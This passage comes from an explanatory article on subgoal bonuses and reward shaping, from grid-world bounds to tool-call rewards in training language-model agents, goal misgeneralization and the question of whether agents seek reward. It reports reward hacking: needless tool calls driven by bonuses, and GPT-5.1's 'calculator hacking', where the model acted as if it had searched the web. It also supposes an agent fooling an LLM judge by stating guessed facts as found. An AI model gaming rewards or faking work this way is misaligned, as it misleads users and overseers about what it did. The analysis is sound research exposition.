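The bound compares the best policy under one reward with the best policy under another, and real training seldom finds either. If the trained policy falls short of the best training return by some amount $\varepsilon$, the same algebra limits its loss to $C + \varepsilon$, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$ without knowing the best policy. Yang and colleagues' theorems for their complete algorithm also include the learner's error as a separate term. An agent that has learned only to fetch the key can have a very large $\varepsilon$, so a small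 $C$ guarantees little about how well it does the task.

Added rewards can also help an agent learn a much better policy, even if they make the theoretical best policy slightly worse. Wang and colleagues' agents rarely solved the larger key-and-door grid without added rewards and almost always solved it with hand-written ones. A designer deciding whether to add a bonus needs to know how it affects both the theoretical best policy and the policy that training produces, and the bound helps only with the first.

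The loss is also an average over episodes. In the detour example, the agent loses an average of 1.5 per episode, which is within the cap of 2. But the loss is concentrated in the 15 additional episodes out of every 100 in which the agent fails to reach the exit, and it loses 10 in each of them. If a failure means a broken robot, the average may be the wrong measure.

The bound limits only losses that the specified reward measures. Suppose two routes to the exit are equally long and equally safe, but one passes the key and crosses a freshly painted floor. The exit reward doesn't depend on the paint, so both routes have the same $J$ and the agent has no preference between them. Adding a bonus for the key makes the agent walk across the paint every time, and the loss in $J$ is still zero.

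Making the bonus smaller doesn't help here. Lowering $C$ can make the measured loss as small as the designer likes, but any positive bonus, whether 0.001 or 1, still decides between two policies that tie under the specified objective. Policies tie when they differ only in side effects that the designer forgot to include in the reward.

### When the best policy stays the same

The best policy changes only if some other policy gains more in bonuses than it loses in true return. In a few situations, this can't happen.

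One is when $C$ is smaller than the gap in $J$ between the best policy and the next-best one. No competitor can then make up the difference, even if it collects every bonus and the best policy collects none. In the detour example the gap is 1.5, so any cap below 1.5 is safe. (The next-best policy here means one that doesn't act at random. A random policy's return is an average of such policies' returns, so it can't overtake them all. If several policies share first place, the bonus may choose among them, at no cost to $J$.)

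This condition is hard to meet because the next-best policy is usually the best one with a trivial mistake. If the exit is worth 1, the best route takes 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, one wasted step lowers the return by about 0.008. If layouts vary and the mistake matters in only one layout out of 100, the gap between the two policies shrinks to about 0.00008. The bonuses in St-Arnaud and colleagues' grid add up to 0.6, thousands of times that gap.

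Forbes and colleagues describe the common practice of shrinking an added reward until the bad behaviour goes away. They caution that this can make the reward less useful and doesn't generally guarantee that the best policies stay the same. This is because a designer can see when an agent stops making large detours, but a gap of 0.00008 is far too small to notice in training results.

For a single optional subgoal in a task without randomness, it is possible to be more exact. Let the exit be $d$ steps away, the subgoal $d_I$ steps away, and the exit another $h$ steps beyond the subgoal. Going straight to the exit is better when

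$$\gamma^{d-1}R_T > \gamma^{d_I-1}\big(b + \gamma^h R_T\big).$$

Solving this inequality for $d$ gives one of Zhai and colleagues' conditions for the agent to take the shortest path to the exit. If the exit and the subgoal are equally far away, it reduces to $b < (1-\gamma^h)R_T$. For $R_T = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus has to stay below 1 if the detour adds one step, and below about 6.5 if it adds ten. Small bonuses are therefore fairly unlikely to cause long detours, and the short detours they can still cause do little harm.

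Without discounting, the best policy also stays the same if it is certain to reach every subgoal, because it then collects the full $C$ and no other policy can collect more. If every competing policy is also certain to reach every subgoal, each return rises by exactly $C$, so the ranking of these policies stays the same too.

A reward can still encourage speed without a discount. MiniGrid's standard reward, for example, falls with the number of steps taken. If the exit in the two-key example gave a reward of 10 × (1 − 0.9 × steps/100) and $\gamma$ were 1, the near key would be worth 8.92 + 5 = 13.92 and the far key 9.10 + 5 = 14.10. The agent would still have a reason to finish quickly, but it would no longer gain anything by getting the key early, so it would choose the far one. Many training set-ups still use a discount factor below 1, which leaves some of the incentive to collect rewards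 early.

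## Subgoal bonuses in training language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions that the model writes. The model writes a request for a web search, a calculation or a close-up of part of an image, the program adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning, and the terms from the grid tasks apply here too. An episode is one attempt at a task. The specified objective is usually a correct final answer, so $R_T$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subgoal can be any tool call, a search in particular, or a milestone such as finding a fact that the answer depends on.

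Developers reward tool calls because agents often fail to use helpful tools. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of the model Qwen3-VL-8B 309 desktop computer tasks. The model could click through each program or call text tools that did the same work directly. The version that reasons in writing before it acts called a tool in only 55 tasks, although 230 had a suitable one. It never called a tool in the media player VLC, where 16 of the 17 tasks had a suitable one.

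A tool call is a less reliable subgoal than the key to a locked door. Access to the tools raised the success rate of the version with written reasoning from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered that of the version without it from 25.4% to 19.5%. Many tasks don't need a tool call, just as the agent doesn't need the key in the grid where the door is already open, and in those tasks a call is an unnecessary step.

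### How training compares attempts

All the training studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The model attempts the same question several times, often 8 or 16, and the program scores each attempt. An attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

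Dividing by the standard deviation means that a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right every time. If only the answer is rewarded, all eight attempts score 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. If there is also a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool, and four of the attempts used one, the scores are 1.1 and 1.0. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would also be +1 and −1 with no bonus if four attempts were right and four wrong. On a question the model has mastered, the 0.1 bonus therefore pushes it towards the tool as hard as the full answer reward pushes it towards a right answer on a question it gets right half the time.

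The bonus matters much less when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If four attempts fail, two succeed without the tool and two succeed with it, their advantages are about −1.00, +0.90 and +1.09 respectively. The bonus should therefore have more influence as the model improves and more groups consist entirely of right answers.

### Three ways to reward a tool call

Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let $u$ be the flag at the end of the attempt, which is 1 if the agent used the tool at least once, and let $N$ be the number of calls. Three common reward forms are:

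| Form | Return of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Unconditional bonus | $A + b\,u$ |
| Bonus behind an outcome gate | $A + b\,A\,u$ |
| Gated bonus that saturates | $A + \min(cN,\,m)\,A$ |

An *outcome gate* pays the bonus only if the whole task succeeds. In the last form, each call adds $c$ until the bonus reaches its maximum, $m$. With $b = 0.2$, the first two forms score the four possible kinds of attempt as follows:

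| Attempt | No bonus | Unconditional | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, without the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the tool | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right, without the tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, with the tool | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The gate changes only the second row. A failed attempt no longer earns a bonus for its tool call, but a success with the call still scores higher than one without it.

The same comparison applies to success rates. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a right answer without the tool and $p_1$ the probability with it. Without a bonus, using the tool increases expected reward only if $p_1 > p_0$. With an unconditional bonus, the condition is $p_1 + b > p_0$, and with a gated one it is $(1+b)\,p_1 > p_0$. Suppose the agent gets 90% of some kind of question right without the tool and 80% with it. With $b = 0.2$, the expected reward for using the tool is 1.00 under the unconditional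 bonus and 0.96 under the gated one. Both exceed 0.90, so either bonus favors using the tool even though the agent gets more answers wrong with it.

The gate makes a bigger difference on hard questions. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time without the tool and never with it, the useless call has an expected reward of 0.2 under the unconditional bonus, twice the 0.1 from trying to answer without the tool, and 0 under the gated bonus.

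This leads to a stronger guarantee than the one for ordinary capped bonuses. A gated bonus can raise the return of any policy by at most a factor of $1 + C$, so with $\pi^*$ and $\pi_b$ as before,

$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \tilde J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \tilde J(\pi_b) \;\le\; (1+C)\,J(\pi_b).$$

The policy that is best with the bonus therefore has a success rate of at least $1/(1+C)$ times the highest achievable rate, or 83% of it when $C = 0.2$. If the highest achievable rate is 10%, this policy succeeds at least 8.3% of the time with a gated bonus, whereas the bound for an ungated bonus of the same size allows a success rate of zero.

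An agent receives a gated bonus only after it succeeds, so unlike the bonus for the key, a gated bonus cannot guide an agent that never succeeds. It can only influence which of several successful methods an agent comes to prefer.

A gate also differs from the end-of-episode repayment in potential-based shaping, because it takes the bonus back only after failures.

### A bonus for up to thirty searches

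In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) used the gated, saturating form of the bonus to train a web-search agent. Their search engine was sensitive to wording, so a sensible query could miss a page that used a different name for the same thing. They wanted the agent to keep rephrasing its queries instead of giving up after the first few.

A second language model graded each answer $y$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward was $0.9y$. The bonus was

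$$\min(0.005N,\; 0.15) \times 0.9y.$$

For a fully correct answer, each call adds 0.0045 to the bonus, up to a cap of 0.135 at 30 calls. An attempt that finds the answer after 3 calls earns a bonus of 0.0135, and it can earn another 0.1215 by making 27 more calls that it doesn't need. Repeating itself is a poor way to add calls, because a separate penalty subtracts 0.05 for each repetition the program detects, which is more than the bonus for eleven calls.

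Partly correct answers also qualify for the bonus, but an agent can't make up for a lower grade by searching more. An answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.776 with the full bonus, while a fully correct answer with no searches earns 0.9. Over many attempts, the argument about the factor of $1 + C$ applies with 0.15 in place of $C$, so the bonus alone can't lower the best policy's average answer score by more than about 13%.

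The trained model, LexiHorizon-9B, was more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B, the model it started from, on three sets of search questions. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus, so these gains can't be attributed to the bonus alone. Their comparisons varied how much text the agent could hold and whether it kept old search results in full.

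In one of those comparisons, an agent that kept every search result made an average of 29.5 calls per question, while one that kept only the five most recent results made 54.9. Both had trained with the same bonus, so the bonus can't explain the difference. The second agent went far past 30 calls, beyond which more calls did not increase the bonus. The extra calls may have improved its answers, or it may have made them out of habit.

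### Zooming in on every question

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, compared training with a gated bonus to the same training without one. They started from Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and had already been trained to zoom in on parts of them. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about where objects are in three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects a person is facing, and tested it on the 5,250 questions in the 3DSRBench benchmark.

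At the start, the model zoomed in during about 20% of attempts. With a reward only for the right answer, this fell to about 2%, even though accuracy was rising. Kim and colleagues then added a bonus from DeepEyes, an earlier image agent. The model gets this bonus for a right answer if it zoomed in at least once, which is the gated form above with a flag. By the end of training with the bonus, the model zoomed in during every attempt.

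| Training | Attempts with a zoom at the end | 3DSRBench accuracy | CV-Bench-3D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Answer reward only | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Answer reward and gated bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Answer reward, zoom forbidden | 0% | 58.1% | – |
| Answer reward and a term for varied output | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

The bonus almost completely changed how the model worked but barely affected its accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points, too little to credit to the bonus with any confidence. An automatic judge extracted the chosen option from each answer. When people checked 128 answers from each model, they disagreed with the judge on 2.3% of answers from the model trained without the bonus and 6.25% from the model trained with it. On CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth and distance, the model trained with the bonus scored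 2.2 points lower than the one trained without it.

Forbidding the zoom throughout training lowered the score by only 1.1 points, so the model does almost as well on these questions without zooming, and a small bonus is enough to determine whether it zooms. GRPO probably strengthened the effect, because on questions the model always got right, only the bonus could make one attempt earn more reward than another. Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

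Partway through training, the model with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often per question as the model without it, but it was looking at the same places. Its zooms on a given question overlapped from one attempt to the next about as much as the other model's did (0.557 and 0.554, on a scale where 1 means identical regions). The reasoning that the model with the bonus wrote before acting also became shorter and more repetitive.

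The best result came from a term that rewards the model for keeping its output varied but doesn't specifically reward zooming. Zooming still fell to about 3% of attempts, but accuracy reached 62.9%, compared with 57.8% when the same term was used and zooming was forbidden. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from exploring with the tool early in training, and that rewarding tool use doesn't produce that exploration.

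They also tried a bonus that rewarded zooming only while the model used the zoom on less than a target share of its attempts at a question, whether or not the answer was correct. Zoom use nevertheless rose to nearly 100% within 20 training steps. A bonus like this stops encouraging zooming once the model reaches the target, but it does nothing to reduce zooming after the model overshoots.

The pattern held in two further tests. On a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, the agent initially zoomed in on about 40% of attempts. This fell to nearly zero without the bonus and rose to 100% with it. A different agent, which answered questions about medical images with a larger set of tools, scored 46.3% with the answer reward alone, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with the term for varied output.

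### When a call helps and when it hurts

A tool call can lead a model to correct an answer it would have got wrong or to miss one it would have got right, and overall accuracy shows only the net effect. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately by testing each saved version of a model with and without access to a zoom tool.

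They call the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it the *call gain*. The *call harm* is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it. Each is a product of three factors. The call gain, for example, is

$$P(\text{wrong without tool}) \times P(\text{calls it on those}) \times P(\text{then right}).$$

A bonus for calling most directly affects the middle factor, which is how often the model calls. The call harm also depends on how often the model calls, but on questions it can already answer, so more calling tends to raise both the gain and the harm.

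Ma and colleagues added a gated bonus of 0.1 to the training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the zoom. With the bonus, the model called the zoom more often, both on questions it could answer unaided and on those it couldn't, and both the call gain and the call harm rose. The chance that a call would fix a wrong answer improved only modestly. Ma and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give numerical values.

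Their figures for training without the bonus help to explain the extra harm. Let $h$ be the probability that calling the tool spoils an answer the model would otherwise get right. On such questions, the expected reward with the bonus is $1.1(1-h)$ for calling and 1 for not calling, so calling earns more when $h$ is below 1/11, or about 9%. At the start of training, calls spoiled 39.8% of the answers that Qwen2.5-VL would otherwise have got right, but by the end they spoiled only 4.4%. At that rate, an agent with the bonus would get more reward by calling the tool on questions it can already answer, even though the calls slightly lower its accuracy.

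The gate doesn't prevent this, because it withholds the bonus only from the few attempts that fail because of the call. To remove the incentive, the bonus would have to depend on whether the call was needed, and the program can't determine that from a single successful attempt.

Qwen3-VL-8B, which had already learned to use the zoom, behaved almost the same with and without the bonus. But the simple calculation predicts that the bonus would make needless calls worthwhile for this model too, because without the bonus its rate of spoiled answers fell from 15.7% to 6.8%, which is also below 9%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's familiarity with the tool.

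Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training without a bonus, and still got wrong when it had the zoom tool. In a sample of 100 where it hadn't called the tool, they judged that it should have in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it zoomed in on the wrong place 52 times and misread a useful close-up 37 times, and in the other 10 the target was hard to make out even after zooming. A bonus for calling the tool can help with the missed calls only if the calls it encourages are better than these unsuccessful ones.

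### Calls that run and change nothing

Fan and colleagues tried an ungated bonus on the desktop tasks. The agent received the bonus for a tool call if the call ran without an error, was of a kind that can change something, and had not already been made with the same arguments in that attempt. There was thus one flag for each combination of tool and arguments.

Those flags stop the agent from earning a bonus twice for an identical call, but they don't usefully cap the total bonus. An agent can change one argument and earn the bonus again, much as it could if a game created a new key each time. In practice, the length of an attempt limited the total, since each attempt had 50 steps with one call per step. Fan and colleagues don't report that their agent exploited this loophole.

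They also added the bonus in an unusual place, directly to the advantage of the step that made the call. In their set-up, the program rescales an attempt's total score and divides it over all the steps, so a bonus included in that score would have shrunk to about a ten-thousandth by the time it reached an individual step. The bonus added to the step's advantage was 0.1, while success or failure changed the advantage by only about 0.07. A call in a failed attempt could therefore have an advantage of −0.07 + 0.1 = +0.03, and training would make that call more likely.

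This means that the formula $\tilde J = J + B$ doesn't describe their training exactly, and that comparing the bonus with the goal reward in the code can be misleading. Success was worth 1 there and failure −1, so a bonus of 0.1 looks minor.

Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the agent called a tool rose from 0.03 to 0.33. When the agent always took its most likely action instead of choosing with some randomness, the share rose from 0.02 to 0.29, so the increase wasn't just due to lucky sampling. But on 48 tasks it hadn't trained on, the agent didn't reliably solve any that it had failed before. Its accuracy on the seven of these tasks that involved spreadsheet tools didn't change.

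The reason is that a call could run without an error and still not do what the task needed. Between 98% and 100% of calls ran without an error, but the agent failed at two demanding kinds of call every time, in all 23 attempts to find and replace text using a search pattern and all 16 attempts to convert a file. The software reported success even when the pattern had matched nothing and the document was unchanged.

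This is the same problem as the flipped brick, but in a spreadsheet. The designers wanted to reward calls that achieved something, but the trigger only checked whether a call had run. A stricter trigger that compared the document before and after the call would have stopped rewarding edits that changed nothing. It still wouldn't have taught the agent to write a correct search pattern, because training can't reinforce correct patterns if the agent never produces one. An outcome gate has the same limitation.

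Two other experiments support the view that the agent lacked the skill to use the tools, not just the willingness. In one, Fan and colleagues trained the agent to imitate its own better-than-average attempts. In the other, they added instructions for the tools to its prompt. Both made the agent call the tools much more often, but neither improved its accuracy. They trained each version only once, so they could have missed a small improvement. They conclude that the agent needs examples of correct calls more than a different reward.

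### Milestones for each question

A bonus for any tool call rewards a pointless search as much as a useful one. A milestone reward instead gives the agent credit for each item on a list of what a particular task requires. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote such lists for questions about images that an agent could answer using cropping, image search and text search.

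A question might include a picture of a building and ask when it opened. The agent would need to identify the building and then look up the date, which makes two milestones. Each milestone has a goal, the tool expected to achieve it and the information the agent should take from the result. A stronger model wrote the milestone lists from the agent's practice attempts, keeping the steps that mattered and adding those that were missing.

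During training, another model judged each call twice. Before the call, it checked whether the agent was pursuing one of the listed goals with the right tool. Afterwards, it checked whether the agent's next piece of reasoning contained the required information. For a question with $n$ milestones, the reward was

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\Big[(1-w)\,I + w\,(G - M) - d\,D\Big],$$

where $I$ is the number of milestones whose information the agent obtained and $G$ is the number whose goals it pursued. $M$ counts calls that matched no goal and $D$ counts repeated calls for the same goal. The weights $\lambda$, $w$ and $d$ are constants.

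Each milestone counts only once in $I$ and once in $G$, so the most an attempt can earn is $\lambda$, which is the total cap $C$. Dividing by $n$ keeps the cap the same for short and long lists of milestones. Otherwise, an agent would earn more from questions with many milestones, as the MineRL agent did from its long list of items.

This reward penalizes repeated calls, whereas a once-per-episode flag only gives them no further bonus. The penalty discourages padding, but it also discourages a sensible second search when the first found nothing. Nong and colleagues, whose search engine often missed relevant pages, were trying to encourage such second searches.

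The penalties also change the bound on lost return, because they can make the bonus negative. An ordinary capped bonus lies between 0 and $C$, but here the possible loss depends on the difference between the bonus's highest and lowest values. A policy that needs steps outside the list to find the right answer could score lower than one that follows the list but is wrong more often.

Long and colleagues used no outcome gate, so an attempt that finds all the evidence but gives a wrong answer still earns the full $\lambda$. They chose this because, with a gate, such an attempt would earn the same as one that found nothing. A milestone reward without a gate can guide an agent before its first success, which the gated bonuses above can't do.

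The 8-billion-parameter model trained with milestone rewards averaged 70.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the next-best agent, SenseNova-MARS-8B. On the four benchmarks that depend on search, the averages were 60.6% and 58.1%. These results show that such training can produce a good agent, but the two agents differ in more than this reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the milestones contributed.

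The second check is meant to solve the spreadsheet problem by giving a call full credit only if the agent gets useful information from it. But that credit now depends on a language model's judgment of what the agent wrote. An agent could learn to phrase its intentions as the judge expects, or to state a guessed fact as if it came from the search. A judge that compared the stated fact with the search result would be harder to fool in this way.

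### Needless calls without any bonus

Knowing how often agents make needless tool calls without a bonus helps in judging whether a bonus causes them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding correct answers but not tool use. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which the model could run Python code.

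In some training runs, the researchers added irrelevant text to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference number from a web index. They then added the same text to mathematics problems. The table shows, for two sets of problems, how many percentage points the rate of web searches rose compared with the same problems without the text.

| Text added to the factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
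|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |

The model's search rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 40.1% with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it. In models trained without any added text, the tag changed the search rate by only −0.3 to 1.8 points.

The answer reward includes no bonus or penalty for these searches. In training, the tag appeared only on questions where searching helped, so searching whenever it appeared did not reduce a model's reward. And if an agent searches needlessly, ignores the result and still answers correctly, the reward reinforces the search along with everything else in the attempt.

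The model seems to have formed a false association only with the tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems. When the researchers added text suggestive of programming to the mathematics problems instead, the model didn't start running needless code on factual questions. The wording also mattered, since programming text on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

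Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently they paired one of the added texts with the factual questions. At 80% consistency, needless searches on DeepMath still rose by 11.7 points, but at 70% the rise disappeared. They ran each version only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

These results are a reason to compare training that uses a tool bonus with otherwise identical training that doesn't. Kim and colleagues made this comparison. Zooming fell to 2% without the bonus and rose to 100% with it, so the bonus clearly caused the difference. If an agent searches too often in ordinary use and no such comparison is available, the habit may have come from a bonus or from a coincidence in its training questions.

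Yang and colleagues removed almost all the needless searches with a penalty of 0.5 for each call that a judge considered unnecessary. This penalty is a negative bonus with no cap. Two such calls cancel the reward for a right answer, so an agent facing a strict judge might do better to guess than to check. That didn't happen in their tests, where accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved.

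### Calculator hacking

The problem has also occurred in a commercial model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and called this "calculator hacking". A training mistake caused this by rewarding superficial use of the web tool.

That description leaves open whether the reward had a cap or a gate, but neither would necessarily have helped. If the trigger tested only whether the model had used the browser, doing one sum there would have earned the bonus, even with a cap of one bonus per attempt. With an outcome gate as well, the model would still have received the bonus when a correct sum led to a correct answer. To prevent this, the trigger would have to test whether the model had looked something up and used what it found.

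Calculator hacking also misleads the user in a way that the needless zooms don't. Someone who believes the model has checked a claim on the web may trust the answer more than they should. A reward for correct answers doesn't penalise the model for misleading the user when the answer happens to be right, so even a very small bonus for appearing to search could make the behaviour worthwhile.

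## What the trained agent keeps when the bonus is gone

A developer who finds that a bonus has caused needless tool calls can remove it and continue training. Whether the calls then stop depends on what the agent learned while earning the bonus. It may have learned a *skill*, such as how to find a key and when a key is useful. It may have picked up a *habit*, which it repeats in familiar situations whether or not it helps. Or the subgoal may have become a *goal*, meaning the agent finds new ways to reach it in new situations and gives up other reward to do so.

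In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish terminal goals, which people value in themselves, from instrumental goals, which people value only as a means to something else. They argue that reward functions often mix the two. A designer who adds a subgoal bonus does this on purpose, and the learning algorithm receives a single number that doesn't show that the key matters only because it opens the door.

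### Why the best policy doesn't settle it

The bound on lost return compares policies by their scores in the training task. It doesn't determine what an agent will do in situations that training never included, and quite different rules can score the same in training. Suppose every training level has a locked door, the exit is worth 1, the key bonus is 0.2 and there is no discounting. Here are three rules an agent might learn:

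- Head for the exit, and fetch the key if the door is locked.
- Fetch the key, then head for the exit.
- Do whatever earns the most reward.

All three rules earn 1.2 in every training level, so the reward is no basis for choosing between them. In a new level with an open door and no bonus, the first rule leads straight to the exit and the second leads to a useless key. The third leads to the exit only if the agent can tell that the bonus is gone.

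When several rules fit, the agent tends to learn the easiest one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a substitute goal may be easier to learn than the real one because it depends on simpler features of the scene or because the agent reaches it more often. A key bonus adds to the second advantage because the agent gets reward at the key as well as at the exit.

More varied training can break the tie. In CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made them much more likely to go for it. But if the designer adds levels with open doors while the bonus is still in place, the first rule earns 1 in those levels and the second earns 1.2, so the agent learns to fetch useless keys.

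Removing the bonus has no immediate effect on most agents, because they don't receive the reward as an input. Their behaviour changes only through further training. A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining bonus from its value estimate at each unrewarded pick-up, so about a tenth of the original bonus is left after 22 pick-ups. Under GRPO, the learned behaviour may not fade at all on questions the model always answers correctly, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal.

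### Surplus keys without a bonus

An agent can become attached to a subgoal without ever earning a bonus for it. The Keys and Chests agents, for example, collected surplus keys although only chests earned them reward. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests, and in training more keys nearly always meant more chests. Collecting the surplus lowered the agent's discounted return because it delayed opening the last chests.

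*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which rebuilt the environment in 2025, notes that an agent that cares only about chests should sometimes make a short detour for a second or third key, if that lets it open later chests sooner. Such a detour is therefore weak evidence that the agent values keys for their own sake, and collecting keys that no remaining chest can use is much better evidence.

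The experiment doesn't show how much a bonus would add. Researchers could train two groups of agents on levels with many chests, one with a bonus capped at the first key and one with no bonus, and count the surplus keys each group collects. The cap might matter, since a bonus for only the first key gives the agent no direct reason to collect a fourth. But a network that has learned to approach one key may approach every key, as the agents that went after the pictures in their inventory display seem to have done.

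### Tool calls after the tool reward ends

In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images using tools that zoom in, rotate, flip, draw lines and mark points. Their method, ToolsRL, has two stages of 200 training steps each.

The first stage rewarded only tool use. For example, the model had to turn a sideways document upright and report which resulting image was correct. The scoring program had the correct orientation, so it could check the result and not just whether a call had run. For zooming, it compared the chosen region with the object's known position. Half of the tool reward depended on the best result anywhere in the attempt, and the other half on the image the model named in its answer.

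The tool reward for one attempt was capped at 1, but the half for the best result still favoured repeated calls. If each call has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns that half 30% of the time with one call and 76% of the time with four independent calls. When Dong and colleagues used only this half, the model made many redundant calls. The half for the named image partly counteracts this, because the model also has to recognise which call worked.

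In the second stage, the model earned reward only for a correct answer in the required format. It could still use the tools, and it made about 3 to 5 calls per question. A model trained on answers alone stayed near one call. A third model, trained with the gated bonus from DeepEyes, made only slightly more calls than that, as one would expect from a bonus that adds nothing after the first call. It often wrote its answer before calling a tool, so those calls can't have helped.

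Dong and colleagues conclude that the first stage gave the model a lasting, tool-centred way of reasoning rather than a short-lived trick for earning reward. Their conclusion is equally consistent with the model having learned a habit or a skill. If the model learned to turn a page the right way up, its tool calls lead to more correct answers, so the answer reward alone can sustain them.

The scores on four benchmarks help distinguish between these interpretations. The first two columns show how closely the answer's text matches the correct answer, and the others show accuracy.

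| Training | Rotated or flipped documents (DocVQA-RF) | Shrunken infographics (InfoVQA-Res) | Small details in large images (VisualProbe) | Tables (TableVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 66.2 |
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Answer reward and gated bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
| Tool stage, then answer reward | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

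The tool stage raised the score on the documents by 14.7 points but did not raise it on the tables. Many of the documents are hard to read without rotating or flipping them, so we would expect this pattern if the agent had learned a skill. The number of tool calls also rose during the second stage, when only correct answers earned reward.

Some of the calls look unnecessary, though. In a closely related training run, the model averaged 4.26 calls per document in the rotated set. About two-thirds of ToolsRL's calls on documents were rotations and flips, which comes to nearly three per document, even though one is always enough to undo the change. The model may have been trying orientations until one looked right, which is a clumsy skill, or it may have been rotating and flipping pages out of habit. On ChartQA-Pro, a set of chart questions, a related run averaged 2.65 calls, but the full method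 scored only 1.2 points higher than training on answers alone.

In the second stage, tool calls lowered the reward only if they spoiled an answer, so the update reinforced needless calls in a successful attempt as much as useful ones. The model's continued use of tools is therefore weaker evidence of attachment than it seems. Calls that carry no penalty don't always persist, though. Kim and colleagues' model could already zoom, but it almost stopped when they trained it on answers alone. Zooming barely helped with their questions about the positions of objects, whereas ToolsRL trained on many images where tools clearly helped. Together, the two results suggest that useful tool calls last and useless ones tend to fade, but the models and their earlier training also differed.

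The existing test data could be used to check whether the model has learned when to rotate, because about three in ten documents in the rotated test set are actually upright. If the model has learned this, it should rotate the upright ones far less often than the others.

### Does the reward itself become the goal?

An agent might also learn the third rule from the locked-door example and pursue reward for its own sake. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not normally produce this result. A reward triggers an update that makes the decisions leading to the reward more likely in similar situations. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, the computations behind its actions are mostly about trash and bins, so the update strengthens those. It strengthens a computation about reward only if that computation was already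 helping to choose the actions.

On this account, a key bonus trains the agent to fetch keys without making it care about the bonus. Removing the bonus stops it from reinforcing that behaviour further but doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. Turner notes that reward shaping is the most prominent exception to the usual view that reward expresses what the designer values, since a designer who adds a shaping reward doesn't value the rewarded event for itself.

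Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the level, training also selects for agents that approach red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't make that their overriding aim.

Critics argue, with good reason, that an agent that understands its training well enough to predict the reward can earn at least as much reward as one that pursues the task, and more whenever the reward and the task differ. Unless the reward matches the task perfectly, training should gradually favour the agent that predicts reward. A subgoal bonus always creates a mismatch where the subgoal is unnecessary.

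That reply doesn't quite establish reward-seeking in the case of a bonus, because an agent that pursues both keys and exits also fits the training reward. Such an agent behaves differently from a reward-seeking one when the trigger is faulty. With the flipped brick, an agent that tracked whatever set off the trigger would have found an easier way to earn the reward, which an agent that pursued real grasps would have missed. So faulty triggers favour reward-seeking more than bonuses as such do, and only in agents that can work out what the trigger tests.

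Turner's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. A note added in 2023 limits it to methods, such as PPO, that adjust a policy directly without a learned model of the environment. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdrew one of the original arguments. It assumed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, but a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

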